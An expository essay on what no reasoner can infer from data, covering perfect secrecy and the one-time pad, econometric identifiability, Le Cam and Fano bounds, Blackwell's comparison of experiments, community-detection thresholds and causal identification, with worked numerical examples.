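# What no amount of intelligence can infer from given data

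## What does it mean for data to leave a question open?

Some questions can't be answered from a given body of data by any reasoner, because every possible answer would have produced the same data. A faster computer or a more capable AI system would not change this. Cryptographers study such limits to prove that a message stays secret. Statisticians and economists study them to find out which features of the world a data set can reveal. The same mathematics is relevant to questions about AI, including what can be learned about training data from a trained model, whether human behaviour is enough to determine human values, and whether tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend.

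Here, a reasoner is whoever draws the inference, whether a person, an AI, or an adversary trying to uncover a secret. Mathematically, a reasoner is any rule that turns data into a guess. The rule may take a thousand years to run and may involve random choices.

### A secret bit and a fair coin

Suppose Alice has a secret bit, 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". She tosses a coin to get a random bit. If the random bit is 0, she publishes her secret bit unchanged, and if it is 1, she publishes the opposite. Eve, an eavesdropper, knows this procedure and sees the published bit but not the coin toss.

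| Secret | Random bit | Output | Chance with a fair coin | Chance with a 60/40 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 40% |

Eve has two hypotheses: the secret is 0, or the secret is 1. The probability she gives to a hypothesis before she sees the output is her prior, and the probability she gives it afterwards is her posterior. What carries her from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the output is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule connects the three:

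posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Alan Turing called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that appeared in typeset form in 2015. He based nearly all his uses of probability in codebreaking on it. In his first example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. The likelihood ratio for a death in bed is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 3, so learning that a man died in bed raises the probability that he died of heart failure from 20% to 40%.

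With Alice's fair coin, an output of 0 has a 50% chance whether the secret is 0 or 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the same holds for an output of 1, so neither output changes Eve's odds. If gossip had already made her 80% sure of a "yes", she remains 80% sure.

However clever Eve is, the output doesn't help her guess the secret. Suppose she guesses 0 with probability *a* when she sees a 0 and with probability *b* when she sees a 1. She then guesses 0 with probability (*a* + *b*)/2 whether the secret is 0 or 1. Her guess is independent of the secret for any *a* and *b*, so she can do no better than to ignore the output and name the answer she already thought more likely.

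### A biased coin and a reused one

The protection depends on the coin being exactly fair. Suppose it gives a 0 with probability 60%, and Eve knows it. An output of 0 then has a 60% chance if the secret is 0 and a 40% chance if the secret is 1. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reasoner who started at 50% moves to 60%. One output may not change Eve's guess. If she was 80% sure of a "yes", an output of 0 only brings her down to about 73%. But the evidence accumulates. If Alice publishes the same secret a hundred times, with a fresh toss of the biased coin each time, Eve can guess whichever output is more common and be right about 98% of the time. With a fair coin, each likelihood ratio would be 1, and so would their product, so a hundred outputs would not change her estimate.

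Reusing a key is a different mistake. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin once and uses the result to hide two secret bits, flipping either both or neither. The two outputs then match exactly when the two secrets match, so Eve, who sees the outputs, knows whether the secrets are equal. She still can't tell what either secret is. If the outputs match, for example, "both 0" and "both 1" were equally likely to produce them. But if she learns one secret some other way, she also knows the other. The same arithmetic applies at every position in longer messages. Course slides from the American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* show that combining two messages hidden with the same key cancels the key and leaves the two messages combined with each other. If both are in ordinary English, Eve learns a lot from this combination, because few pairs of sensible sentences fit it.

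### Perfect secrecy

Alice's coin is a counterexample to Edgar Allan Poe's 1841 claim, quoted at the start of the textbook chapter *Cryptography*, that people can solve any cipher that people can devise. The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the general theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy has unlimited time and manpower and knows everything about the cipher except the key (Alice's coin toss). A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every enciphered text the enemy might intercept, the posterior probability of each message equals its prior probability. Shannon proved that this holds exactly when each enciphered text is equally probable under all messages, so that every likelihood ratio is 1. In an equivalent test from MIT lecture notes, Alice enciphers one of two messages, chosen by a fair toss, and the cipher passes if every adversary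 has a probability of exactly one half of guessing correctly which one she sent.

The one-time pad encrypts a message of any length so that the output leaves open what the message says. It does this by using a separate fair coin toss for each bit. Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* gives a short proof. For any message of *n* bits and any output of *n* bits, exactly one key turns the first into the second, namely the key with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere. All 2^*n* keys are equally likely, so every output has probability 1/2^*n*, whatever the message was.

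The drawback of perfect secrecy is the length of the key it requires. Every message must be able to produce any output that Eve might see. No single key can turn two messages into the same output, because the recipient could not tell which one was sent. So there must be at least as many keys as messages, and a twenty-bit message needs about a million possible keys. Shannon thought such systems practical for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where very few messages were possible. His extreme case was a table for enciphering "yes" and "no", which is the same as Alice's coin.

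### Identifiable and underdetermined quantities

While Shannon was working on secrecy, economists met the same obstacle in data that no one was trying to hide. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) considered a market in which supply and demand are both straight lines that shift at random from one period to the next. The economist sees only the price and the quantity sold in each period. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, mixes two thirds of the demand equation with one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as demand. The prankster then presents a second mixture as supply. As long as the false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up, the economist cannot detect the substitution, however many observations they collect, because any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy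 the false ones.

Koopmans called a quantity identifiable if knowing the full probability distribution of the data would be enough to determine it. A quantity is underdetermined, or non-identifiable, if two or more of its values give the same distribution. The definition assumes unlimited data to separate this problem from that of having too small a sample. With Alice's biased coin, one output leaves Eve 60% sure of the secret, but the secret is identifiable, so enough repetitions would reveal it.

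Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, called two hypotheses observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of data. All the hypotheses that generate the same distribution form an equivalence class. Data can identify the right class, but not the right hypothesis within it. Shannon found such classes in ciphers and called them residue classes. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret random table, and Eve intercepts one three-letter word whose last two letters are the same. The original word could be "see", "too", "all" or "egg". Each fits the intercepted word equally well, so her odds between "see" and "egg" are the same as the odds of meeting those words in English.

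Data can answer a question even when several hypotheses remain possible, as long as those hypotheses all imply the same answer. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define a function of the unknowns as identifiable when it has the same value in all observationally equivalent hypotheses. For example, when a coin is reused, Eve can tell whether the two secrets are equal even though she can't determine what they are.

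A reasoner can become confident about a quantity that the data don't determine. Suppose Alice's coin favours one side 60 to 40, Eve does not know which side, and Alice publishes the same secret thousands of times. About 60% of the outputs are 0. Either the secret is 0 and the coin favours 0, or the secret is 1 and the coin favours 1. Both hypotheses predict the same distribution of outputs, so more outputs can't change the odds between them. If Eve began with even odds on the secret but thought it three times as likely that the coin favours 0, she will end up 75% confident that the secret is 0. The outputs did raise her confidence, and her calculation is correct, but the 75% comes from her prior opinion about the coin. Given the same outputs, a reasoner with the opposite opinion will be 75% confident that the secret is 1.

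### Three reasons why an inference fails

When nobody can answer a question from the data, the data may not contain the answer, which is called an information barrier. Or the data may contain the answer, but extracting it would take too much computation, which is called a computational barrier. It is also possible that nobody has yet had the skill or the money to extract it.

In a letter-substitution cipher, intercepting more text can replace the information barrier with a computational one. A single intercepted letter could stand for any letter, so secrecy is perfect. Shannon estimated that quite a number of English fragments would fit 15 intercepted letters. At about 30 letters, there is normally only one solution, so the information barrier is gone, but finding that solution by brute force is impractical. There are about 4 × 10^26 substitution tables, and a machine that tried a million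 a second would take some 6 trillion years on average to reach the right one. (Shannon wrote 3 trillion because his count of the tables was half the true one.) A better method removes this computational obstacle. Shannon estimated that just counting how often each letter occurs in a 200-letter text cuts the number of candidate tables by a factor of about a trillion.

Venona, the American project to read Soviet secret messages of the 1940s, is an example of a question left open by a lack of skill or money. According to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a history from the US National Security Agency, the US Army began collecting the messages in 1939 but made no serious attempt to read them until February 1943, because it believed the system was unbreakable. The messages used one-time pads, but the Soviet manufacturer, under pressure from the German advance on Moscow, had produced about 35,000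 duplicate pages. Analysts found signs of the reuse in October 1943. Even then, people generally believed that two messages on the same page were not enough to work with, until the analysts invented techniques for it. They read the first message in 1946 and eventually read about 3,000 at least in part. People had mistaken a shortage of effort and technique for an information barrier, because they applied the correct mathematics of the one-time pad to keys that did not meet its conditions.

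Only the information barrier is independent of capability. Better hardware, better algorithms, larger budgets and greater intelligence all enlarge the set of rules for turning data into guesses that somebody can actually carry out. An argument about information already covers every rule, including those that nobody will ever be able to carry out. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening describes Shannon's question as how much information about the message remains in the enciphered text, however difficult or expensive it may be to extract. Progress may, however, overcome a computational barrier. Shannon warned designers of practical ciphers that resisting all the standard methods of attack is not enough, since new methods had broken many systems built to withstand the old ones.

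### What a claim of impossibility has to name

A claim that nobody can infer something can be proved or refuted only if it specifies the hidden quantity, the data, the side information allowed (what the reasoner knows from other sources) and the set of hypotheses under consideration. For Alice's coin, the full claim is that a reasoner who sees one output and knows the procedure, but knows nothing about how this toss came out, cannot tell whether the secret is 0 or 1.

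Two general accounts of identification have nearly the same form. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identification using a set of possibilities, a map from each possibility to what we observe, and a map from each possibility to what we want to learn. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) distinguishes the unknown quantity, the information that unlimited data would provide, and the model, and argues that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. Both accounts can include side information in the data or the model, but it deserves separate treatment because an adversary often has some.

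Changing any one of the four can change whether the question is open. If the question is whether Alice sent anything at all, rather than what she sent, Eve can answer it from the output. If Eve also sees a second output made with the same toss, she learns whether the two secrets match. If she sees the coin, she can work out what Alice sent. In Koopmans's market, suppose that rainfall affects supply but not demand. If the economist also records rainfall, the demand curve becomes identifiable, because any false mixture would include rainfall, which does not belong in the demand equation. The supply curve stays underdetermined until the economist also assumes that the random shifts in supply and demand are independent of each other, which rules out the remaining mixtures. Koopmans and Reiersol held that scientific honesty requires researchers to choose their assumptions from prior knowledge,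 and perhaps for simplicity, but never in order to make the quantity of interest identifiable.

Adding hypotheses, unlike adding data or side information, cannot settle a question that was left open. If two hypotheses give the same distribution of data, a third does not help to separate them, so a proof of underdetermination still holds if its author forgot some hypotheses. A proof that something *is* identifiable can fail, because a single overlooked hypothesis may fit the data equally well. Turing raised this problem with one of his own calculations, which gave odds of about 60 to 1 that a pair of letters recurring in three messages reflected a fixed rule. He called the argument partly fallacious because it allowed only for a fixed rule or pure chance. He listed four other explanations and added that there would always be theories nobody had yet suggested.

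## How can one prove that no reasoner could infer something?

Nobody can check every possible reasoner, so the proofs work from the data. They measure how much the data would differ if the answer were different, and then show that this difference limits every rule for guessing the answer. Perfect secrecy is the special case where the difference is zero. The methods below also cover the more common case where the data hold some information about the answer, but too little to infer it.

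### Two hypotheses and one guess

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to give heads 51% of the time, and a reasoner has to guess which from a sequence of flips. Any deterministic rule for guessing is equivalent to a list of the sequences for which the reasoner says "biased". The rule is right if the coin is biased and the sequence is on the list, or if the coin is fair and the sequence is not on the list. Its success rate is therefore one half, plus half the difference between the probability that the biased coin produces a sequence on the list and the probability that the fair coin does.

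The largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event is their total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. No list can do better than that, so:

best success rate = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

A reasoner reaches this rate by listing every result that is more probable under the biased coin, that is, every result with a likelihood ratio above 1. Random choices don't help, because a rule that uses them just picks a list at random, and on average that does no better than using the best list every time. *About the lower bounds for the multiple testing problem* (2018) credits the bound to a 1973 paper by the statistician Lucien Le Cam and notes that it is exact.

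After one flip the distance is 0.01, so the best success rate is 50.5%. For a hundred flips the distance is awkward to compute directly, because total variation distances don't add up from flip to flip. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, does add up. By Pinsker's inequality (proved in Polyanskiy and Wu, *Information Theory*, 2023), the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Each flip contributes about 0.0002 to the divergence, so a hundred flips contribute 0.02, and the distance is at most 0.1. No reasoner can therefore be right more than 55% of the time after a hundred flips.

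Approximating the number of heads by a bell curve gives a more accurate figure of about 54%. After 10,000 flips the best rate is about 84%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 27,000 flips. The number of flips needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two coins' chances of heads, so if the biased coin gave heads 50.1% of the time, reaching each of these rates would take a hundred times as many flips.

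The bound also applies to reasoners who estimate the coin's chance of heads instead of choosing between 50% and 51%. They could turn an estimate into a choice by picking whichever of the two is nearer, and the choice would be right whenever the estimate was off by less than half a percentage point. So after 100 flips, any estimation method will be off by half a point or more at least 45% of the time for at least one of the two coins. Comparing two hypotheses is therefore enough to limit a search over infinitely many. More general versions of the bound compare averages over groups of hypotheses. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives these versions from a single inequality and extends them to reasoners who choose which data to collect next.

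### Computation adds no information

Mutual information is another measure of how much information data hold. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If Alice hides her secret with the 60/40 coin and Eve starts at even odds, the published bit holds 0.029 bits of information about the secret, compared with none if the coin is fair.

Let *X* be the secret, *Y* the data, and *Z* anything that a reasoner works out from *Y* alone, such as a summary, a trained model or a guess. The data-processing inequality is:

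I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

The proof adds up the information that *Y* and *Z* together hold about *X* in two ways. The total is the information in *Y* plus whatever *Z* adds, which is nothing, because anyone with *Y* could have worked out *Z* without knowing *X*. The total is also the information in *Z* plus whatever *Y* adds, which can't be negative. So *Z* alone can't hold more information about *X* than *Y* does. A similar inequality holds for total variation distance, so processing the data can't raise the best success rate either.

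Some processing loses no relevant information. For example, the number of heads in a hundred flips contains as much information about the coin's bias as the full sequence. Noise always destroys some information, and Polyanskiy and Wu give a minimum loss for many kinds of noise. If a clerk copies Alice's published bit but flips it 40% of the time, at most 4% of the information survives. Eve's best success rate falls from 60% to 52%, and she can't restore it by doing anything with the copy.

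The inequality requires that *Z* depend on the secret only through *Y*. A reasoner who looks something up elsewhere adds a second source, and two sources together can hold more information about the secret than the sum of what each holds alone. With a fair coin, neither Alice's output nor the coin toss alone holds any information about her secret, but together they reveal it completely.

### Many possible secrets

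With more than two possible answers, Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on success. If all the secrets are equally likely, then:

error rate ≥ 1 − (bits leaked + 1) / log₂(number of secrets)

Suppose there are 2^20 equally likely secrets, about a million, and 5 bits leak. Any reasoner's guess is then wrong at least 1 − 6/20, or 70%, of the time. Identifying the secret takes 20 bits, so a guess that is right 30% of the time carries about 30% of 20 bits, or 6, minus at most one bit because the reasoner can't tell which guesses are right. This leaves at least 5 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the guess can't carry more information about the secret than the leak did, so a success rate above 30% is impossible.

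Below this limit, Eve's chance of guessing the secret depends greatly on how the 5 bits are leaked. If Alice publishes the first five digits of a twenty-digit binary secret, Eve still has 32,768 candidates and will almost never guess right. If Alice instead publishes the whole secret with probability one quarter, and otherwise a blank, the leak still averages 5 bits, but Eve succeeds 25% of the time. Fano's inequality covers both cases because it depends only on the average number of bits leaked.

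An approximate guess needs less information, so the limit is weaker. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to guesses that only need to be within some distance of the truth. If the secret is a number between one and a million and Eve only has to guess within 500 of it, a correct guess needs about 10 bits instead of 20. With the same 5-bit leak, she is then wrong at least 40% of the time.

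For a secret with only two values, the formula is useless because log₂ 2 is 1, so the lower limit on the error rate is never above zero. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) nevertheless cites it for a yes/no question, whether a given text was among those that a language model was supposed to forget. The paper's conclusion that a low error rate implies some remaining information is still correct, because a sharper form of the inequality supports it. In the sharper form, for a yes/no secret with even odds, the uncertainty in bits about whether the reasoner's guess is right must be at least 1 minus the number of bits leaked. With Alice's 0.029 bits, this gives an error rate of at least 40%, which is exactly Eve's error rate.

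### When one source is better for every purpose

The two 5-bit leaks raise the question of when one source of data is better than another. The American mathematician David Blackwell answered it in papers of 1951 and 1953 by comparing what a decision-maker could gain from each of two sources about the same unknown. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who has A, but doesn't know the truth, could produce B by adding noise. The clerk's copy, for example, is a garbling of Alice's output. Blackwell's theorem states that A is at least as good as B for every decision problem and every prior exactly when B is a garbling of A. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that every strategy available with B is also available with A.

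If B is a garbling of A, someone who holds A can add the noise to get B and then act as they would have acted on B, so they can do at least as well in any decision problem. The converse is harder, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it geometrically. The strategies available with A form a convex set. If B is not a garbling of A, B allows some strategy outside this set, and a flat surface separates that strategy from the set. Using the surface's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which someone with B can do better than someone with A.

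The theorem is useful for impossibility proofs because it extends limits from one data set to another. If data set B is a garbling of data set A, no question that is unanswerable from A can be answered from B. A single decision problem in which B does better than A is enough to show that B is not a garbling of A.

More mutual information isn't enough to make a source better. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, constructed an example that can be recast as a medical one. A patient is healthy with probability 3/8, has illness A with probability 3/8, or has illness B with probability 1/4. The doctor can give one of two treatments, each of which cures one illness and does nothing for anyone else. There are two tests, and each has two possible results:

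| Result | Healthy | Illness A | Illness B | Best chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, negative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Test 1, positive | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Test 2, negative | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Test 2, positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For both tests, half of all results are positive. Test 2 holds about 0.66 bits of information about the patient's condition and Test 1 only 0.31. Yet a doctor cures half of all patients with Test 1 and only three in eight with Test 2. Much of the extra information in Test 2 concerns who is healthy, which makes no difference to the choice of treatment. Test 2 would be better for another decision, such as whom to send home. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so neither is better for every purpose.

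Blackwell's theorem assumes a reasoner who makes the best use of the data. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes a class of rules for updating beliefs, other than Bayes' rule, under which a reasoner does worse with the more informative source in at least one decision problem. Such rules don't weaken an impossibility proof, because a reasoner who makes mistakes can't do better than one who makes none.

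Comparing sources over many observations is harder, and the theory is incomplete. One source may fail to be better than another for every purpose with a single observation from each, yet become better with a hundred from each. For unknowns with three or more values, Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz conjectured a test for when this happens. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) refutes the conjecture with a computer-checked counterexample in which one source passes the test, but no number of observations makes it better for every purpose.

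### Impossible or merely hard?

All four methods ignore how much computation an inference takes. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, trace this approach to Shannon, whose maxim they give as "information first, then computation". They use the approach to work out how well a learner with unlimited computing power could do. Mathematicians have studied both the information barrier and the computational barrier in random networks.

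Suppose a network has *n* people in two hidden groups, with each person's group decided by a coin toss. Any two people are friends with probability *a*/*n* if they are in the same group and *b*/*n* if they are not. The reasoner sees who is friends with whom and has to work out the groups. It can't place everyone correctly, because some people have no friends, about 5% if the average is three, and the network gives no clue to their group. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) makes this point for all networks of this kind. The aim is therefore to divide people more accurately than random guessing would, by a margin that doesn't vanish as the network grows.

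In 2011 the physicists Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová predicted a sharp threshold for this. Recovery should be possible with a fast method if (*a* − *b*)² is greater than 2(*a* + *b*), and impossible if it is smaller. Two networks with the same average number of friends fall on opposite sides:

| | *a* = 4, *b* = 2 | *a* = 5, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average friends in own group | 2 | 2.5 |
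| Average friends in other group | 1 | 0.5 |
| (*a* − *b*)² | 4 | 16 |
| 2(*a* + *b*) | 12 | 12 |
| Better than chance? | Impossible | Possible, with a fast method |

A version of the data-processing inequality explains the result for the first network, where friends share a group two thirds of the time. Suppose we choose one person and learn the true group of everybody exactly ten friendships away. Each friendship acts as a noisy copy that gets the group wrong one time in three, so it passes on at most a ninth of the information. Each step outward reaches three times as many people, so the total information shrinks to a third or less. The groups of the roughly 59,000 people ten steps away therefore provide less than 0.00002 bits about the chosen person. In the second network, a friendship is wrong only one time in six and can pass on up to four ninths of the information. Three times four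 ninths is more than 1, so this argument does not rule out that information from far away survives.

This reasoning treats the network as a tree, which has no loops. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) proved that the conclusion holds for the network itself. At or below the threshold, the chance that two people picked in advance share a group stays at one half even after the reasoner has seen all the friendships. Below the threshold, the reasoner can't even tell reliably whether the network has groups. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the network contains 4.67 triangles of mutual friends on average, compared with 4.5 in a network with equally many friendships but no groups. Chance variation is about 2 in either direction. Longer loops don't help, because the difference is even smaller relative to the variation. Above the threshold, the difference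 grows faster than the variation as the loops get longer, so counting long loops in a large enough network reveals that groups exist.

Soon after, Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2013), in *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture*, and independently Laurent Massoulié, proved the other half of the prediction, that fast methods recover the groups above the threshold. So with two groups, there is no range in which recovery is possible but only slow methods can achieve it.

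Fast methods work above the physicists' threshold for any fixed number of groups. With five or more groups, a reasoner with unlimited time can also beat chance somewhat below the threshold, for example by searching through all possible groupings. For five groups and a thousand people, there are about 10^699 ways to assign people to groups. No fast method is known in this range, but the network does contain enough information to beat chance, so any barrier is computational. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) review these results in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*.

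The evidence for this barrier is weaker than a proof of impossibility. Chin and colleagues studied methods that count small patterns of friendships, such as triangles and short chains, and add up the counts with some weight on each. They proved that below the threshold no such method can tell whether two people share a group. This holds even if the patterns become fairly large and the number of groups grows with the network, as long as the number of groups stays well below the square root of the number of people. Many of the best known algorithms work this way, so the result suggests that every fast method fails, but it doesn't rule out a fast method of some other kind.

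Chin and colleagues found a fast method that works below the threshold when the number of groups is well above the square root of the number of people (well over a thousand groups for a million people). It counts long paths through the network that never turn straight back. Previously, nobody had a firm prediction for this case. A better algorithm can thus move the limit of what is practical, but no algorithm will recover the two groups when *a* = 4 and *b* = 2.

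Different data could make a better inference possible. If the reasoner learns which group one of a person's friends belongs to, it can place that person in the correct group two times in three.

### Can a strong prior get around the proof?

A reasoner can be both confident and right without any data. If nine in ten coins from a mint are fair, someone who always says "fair" will be right 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict a proof that limits the success rate to 55% after a hundred flips, because the proof assumes that the coin is equally likely to be fair or biased before any flips.

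The same argument works when one hypothesis starts out more likely than the other. The data can then raise the success rate above that of guessing from the prior alone by at most the total variation distance times the prior probability of the less likely hypothesis, so if the distance is zero, the data can't raise it at all. Someone who starts 80% sure that the coin is fair can raise their success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points with a hundred flips.

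With many possible secrets, the guarantee can be considerably weaker if some secrets are much more likely than others. Polyanskiy and Wu give a form of Fano's inequality for unequal probabilities, which uses the probability of the most likely secret instead of the number of secrets. Suppose there are a million possible passwords, but one person in a hundred chooses the same one. After a 5-bit leak, the guaranteed minimum error rate is then about 10%, compared with 70% if all passwords were equally likely. Anyone relying on the inequality has to know how predictable the secret was before the leak.

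*On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) also derives a form of Le Cam's bound that needs no prior. Under at least one of the two hypotheses, every rule has an error rate of at least (1 − total variation distance)/2. More precisely, the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the distance, which is 92% after a hundred flips. A reasoner that calls only 5% of fair coins biased will therefore call at least 87% of biased coins fair. A strong prior shifts errors to the hypothesis that the reasoner considers unlikely. This is worthwhile only if that hypothesis really is rare, not just rare in the reasoner's opinion, and missing it would not be very harmful.

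Whether the confidence is justified depends on where the prior came from. If it came from records of the mint, those records are evidence and belong in the side information. A more capable reasoner may well have collected more such evidence or understood it better. We then have to redo the proof with the larger body of data, and it may fail. If the prior wasn't based on evidence, the confidence only reflects an opinion, as Eve's 75% did when she didn't know which side Alice's coin favoured. Jeon and Van Roy likewise define their ideal learner relative to a prior that reflects the learner's own beliefs, and they treat separately the case where those beliefs don't fit the world.

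Averages can also hide bad cases. Fano's inequality guarantees that Eve fails at least 70% of the time when 5 bits of a 20-bit secret leak on average. This guarantee holds even if Alice publishes the whole secret one time in four, but it doesn't protect the people whose secrets she publishes.

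## When do causes and hidden variables stay undetermined, and what can experiments settle?

If two quantities rise and fall together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Sometimes no number of observations can separate these possibilities. Suppose that X and Y each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider two hypotheses:

- X causes Y: Y = 0.5X + noise
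- Y causes X: X = 0.5Y + noise

The noise also follows a bell curve, is independent of the cause, and has a variance of 0.75, which brings the variance of the effect up to 1. The joint distribution of two such variables depends only on their averages, variances and correlation. Both hypotheses give the same averages and variances and a correlation of 0.5, so they predict exactly the same data. Under either one, for instance, Y averages 1 in cases where X happens to be 2.

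The hypotheses predict different results when someone intervenes and sets X to 2, whatever its value would have been otherwise. Y will then average 1 if X causes Y, but 0 if Y causes X, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause.

A hidden common cause adds further possibilities. Let H be another bell-curve variable, which nobody records. Perhaps H raises both X and Y, and neither affects the other. Or perhaps X lowers Y one for one, but H raises both strongly enough to mask this, as in X = 0.9H + noise and Y = −X + 1.67H + noise. With the right amounts of noise, all four hypotheses produce the same data:

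| Hypothesis | Average Y when X happens to be 2 | Average Y when someone sets X to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0 |
| H causes both, X has no effect on Y | 1 | 0 |
| H causes both, X lowers Y | 1 | −2 |

By adjusting the strength of H, one can make the data fit any effect of X on Y, positive or negative and however large.

### What patterns of independence reveal

With three or more variables, observations can reveal some causal directions. Suppose A causes B and B causes C. A and C are then correlated, but anyone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A. The same holds if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. These three arrangements are Markov equivalent, which means they imply the same independences among the variables.

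If A and C both cause B, the pattern is different. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but once we know that the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. We can infer the direction of both arrows from data with this pattern.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count 25 ways to draw causal arrows among three variables without creating a loop. These fall into 11 classes of Markov equivalent graphs. Six of the 25 link every pair of variables directly, and all six are in the same class because they imply no independences. So the more densely connected a system is, the less we can infer about direction from its independences.

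Even this method assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not a coincidence. Alice's fair coin violates this assumption. If her secret bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, then any two of the secret, the coin toss and the output are independent of each other but together determine the third, so we can't tell from the data which of the three she computed from the other two.

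### Hidden causes and the causal hierarchy

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, all of them survive and everyone else dies. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. So most people who take it would probably have survived anyway.

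If the records include blood pressure, a reasoner can compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, then average the results over the whole population. This gives the correct figures of 25% and 40%. The method works only because nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who survives, and the reasoner has to know that from a source other than the records. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly when a causal question has a computable answer, given a graph of what affects what. If nobody recorded blood pressure, the records don't determine the drug's effect.

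Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers: seeing (what is in the records?), doing (what would happen if we intervened?) and imagining (what would have happened if we had acted differently?). Their causal hierarchy theorem states that complete knowledge of one layer almost never determines everything in the layer above. Here "almost never" means that if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

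Every causal model has a rival that produces the same observations but disagrees about the effect of some intervention. For example, suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated. The treatment may do nothing, or there may be a quarter of patients who would recover only with the treatment but never take it. The records would be the same in both cases, but in the second, giving the treatment to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

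Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more computation nor more data of the same kind can overcome this lack of information. In a family of models studied in *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the information needed to predict interventions, beyond what infinitely many observations provide, grows with the square of the number of variables. The theorem does not rule out answering particular causal questions from observations if the reasoner knows enough about the system to exclude rival causal models.

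### How an assumption can settle the direction

In *Causal Inference* (2025), Wang, Richardson and Robins stress that drawing conclusions about interventions requires more assumptions than describing associations. For X and Y, an assumption about the shape of the noise is enough to determine the causal direction. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observations determine every causal direction if each variable is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and there are no causal loops or hidden common causes.

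Assume that an effect is a linear function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Let X be +1 or −1, depending on a fair coin toss, and let Y be X plus another +1 or −1 from a second toss, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. Now suppose instead that Y causes X. The best-fitting line is X = 0.5Y, and whatever it fails to predict must be noise. The line predicts X perfectly when Y is 2 or −2, but is off by 1 in either direction when Y is 0. The noise therefore depends on Y, which contradicts the assumption, so Y is not the cause. If X and the noise added to it both followed bell curves, the leftover noise would be independent of whichever variable was taken as the cause, and the test couldn't identify the real one.

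The coin data show that X causes Y only if we assume that the noise is independent of the cause. Without that assumption, Y could be the cause. The data would be the same if Y were picked first and X were then set to half of Y, except when Y was 0, in which case a coin toss decided X. The conclusion that X causes Y is therefore no more certain than the assumption.

### Hidden sources

A related problem is recovering hidden variables from measurements that mix them. If two people talk at once and two microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices, software can usually separate the voices. This again works because the signals don't follow bell curves. If they did, many pairs of voices would explain the recordings equally well.

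When the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity returns for every kind of signal. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved a version for machine learning methods that try to describe images by a few separate factors, without labels to show what the factors are.

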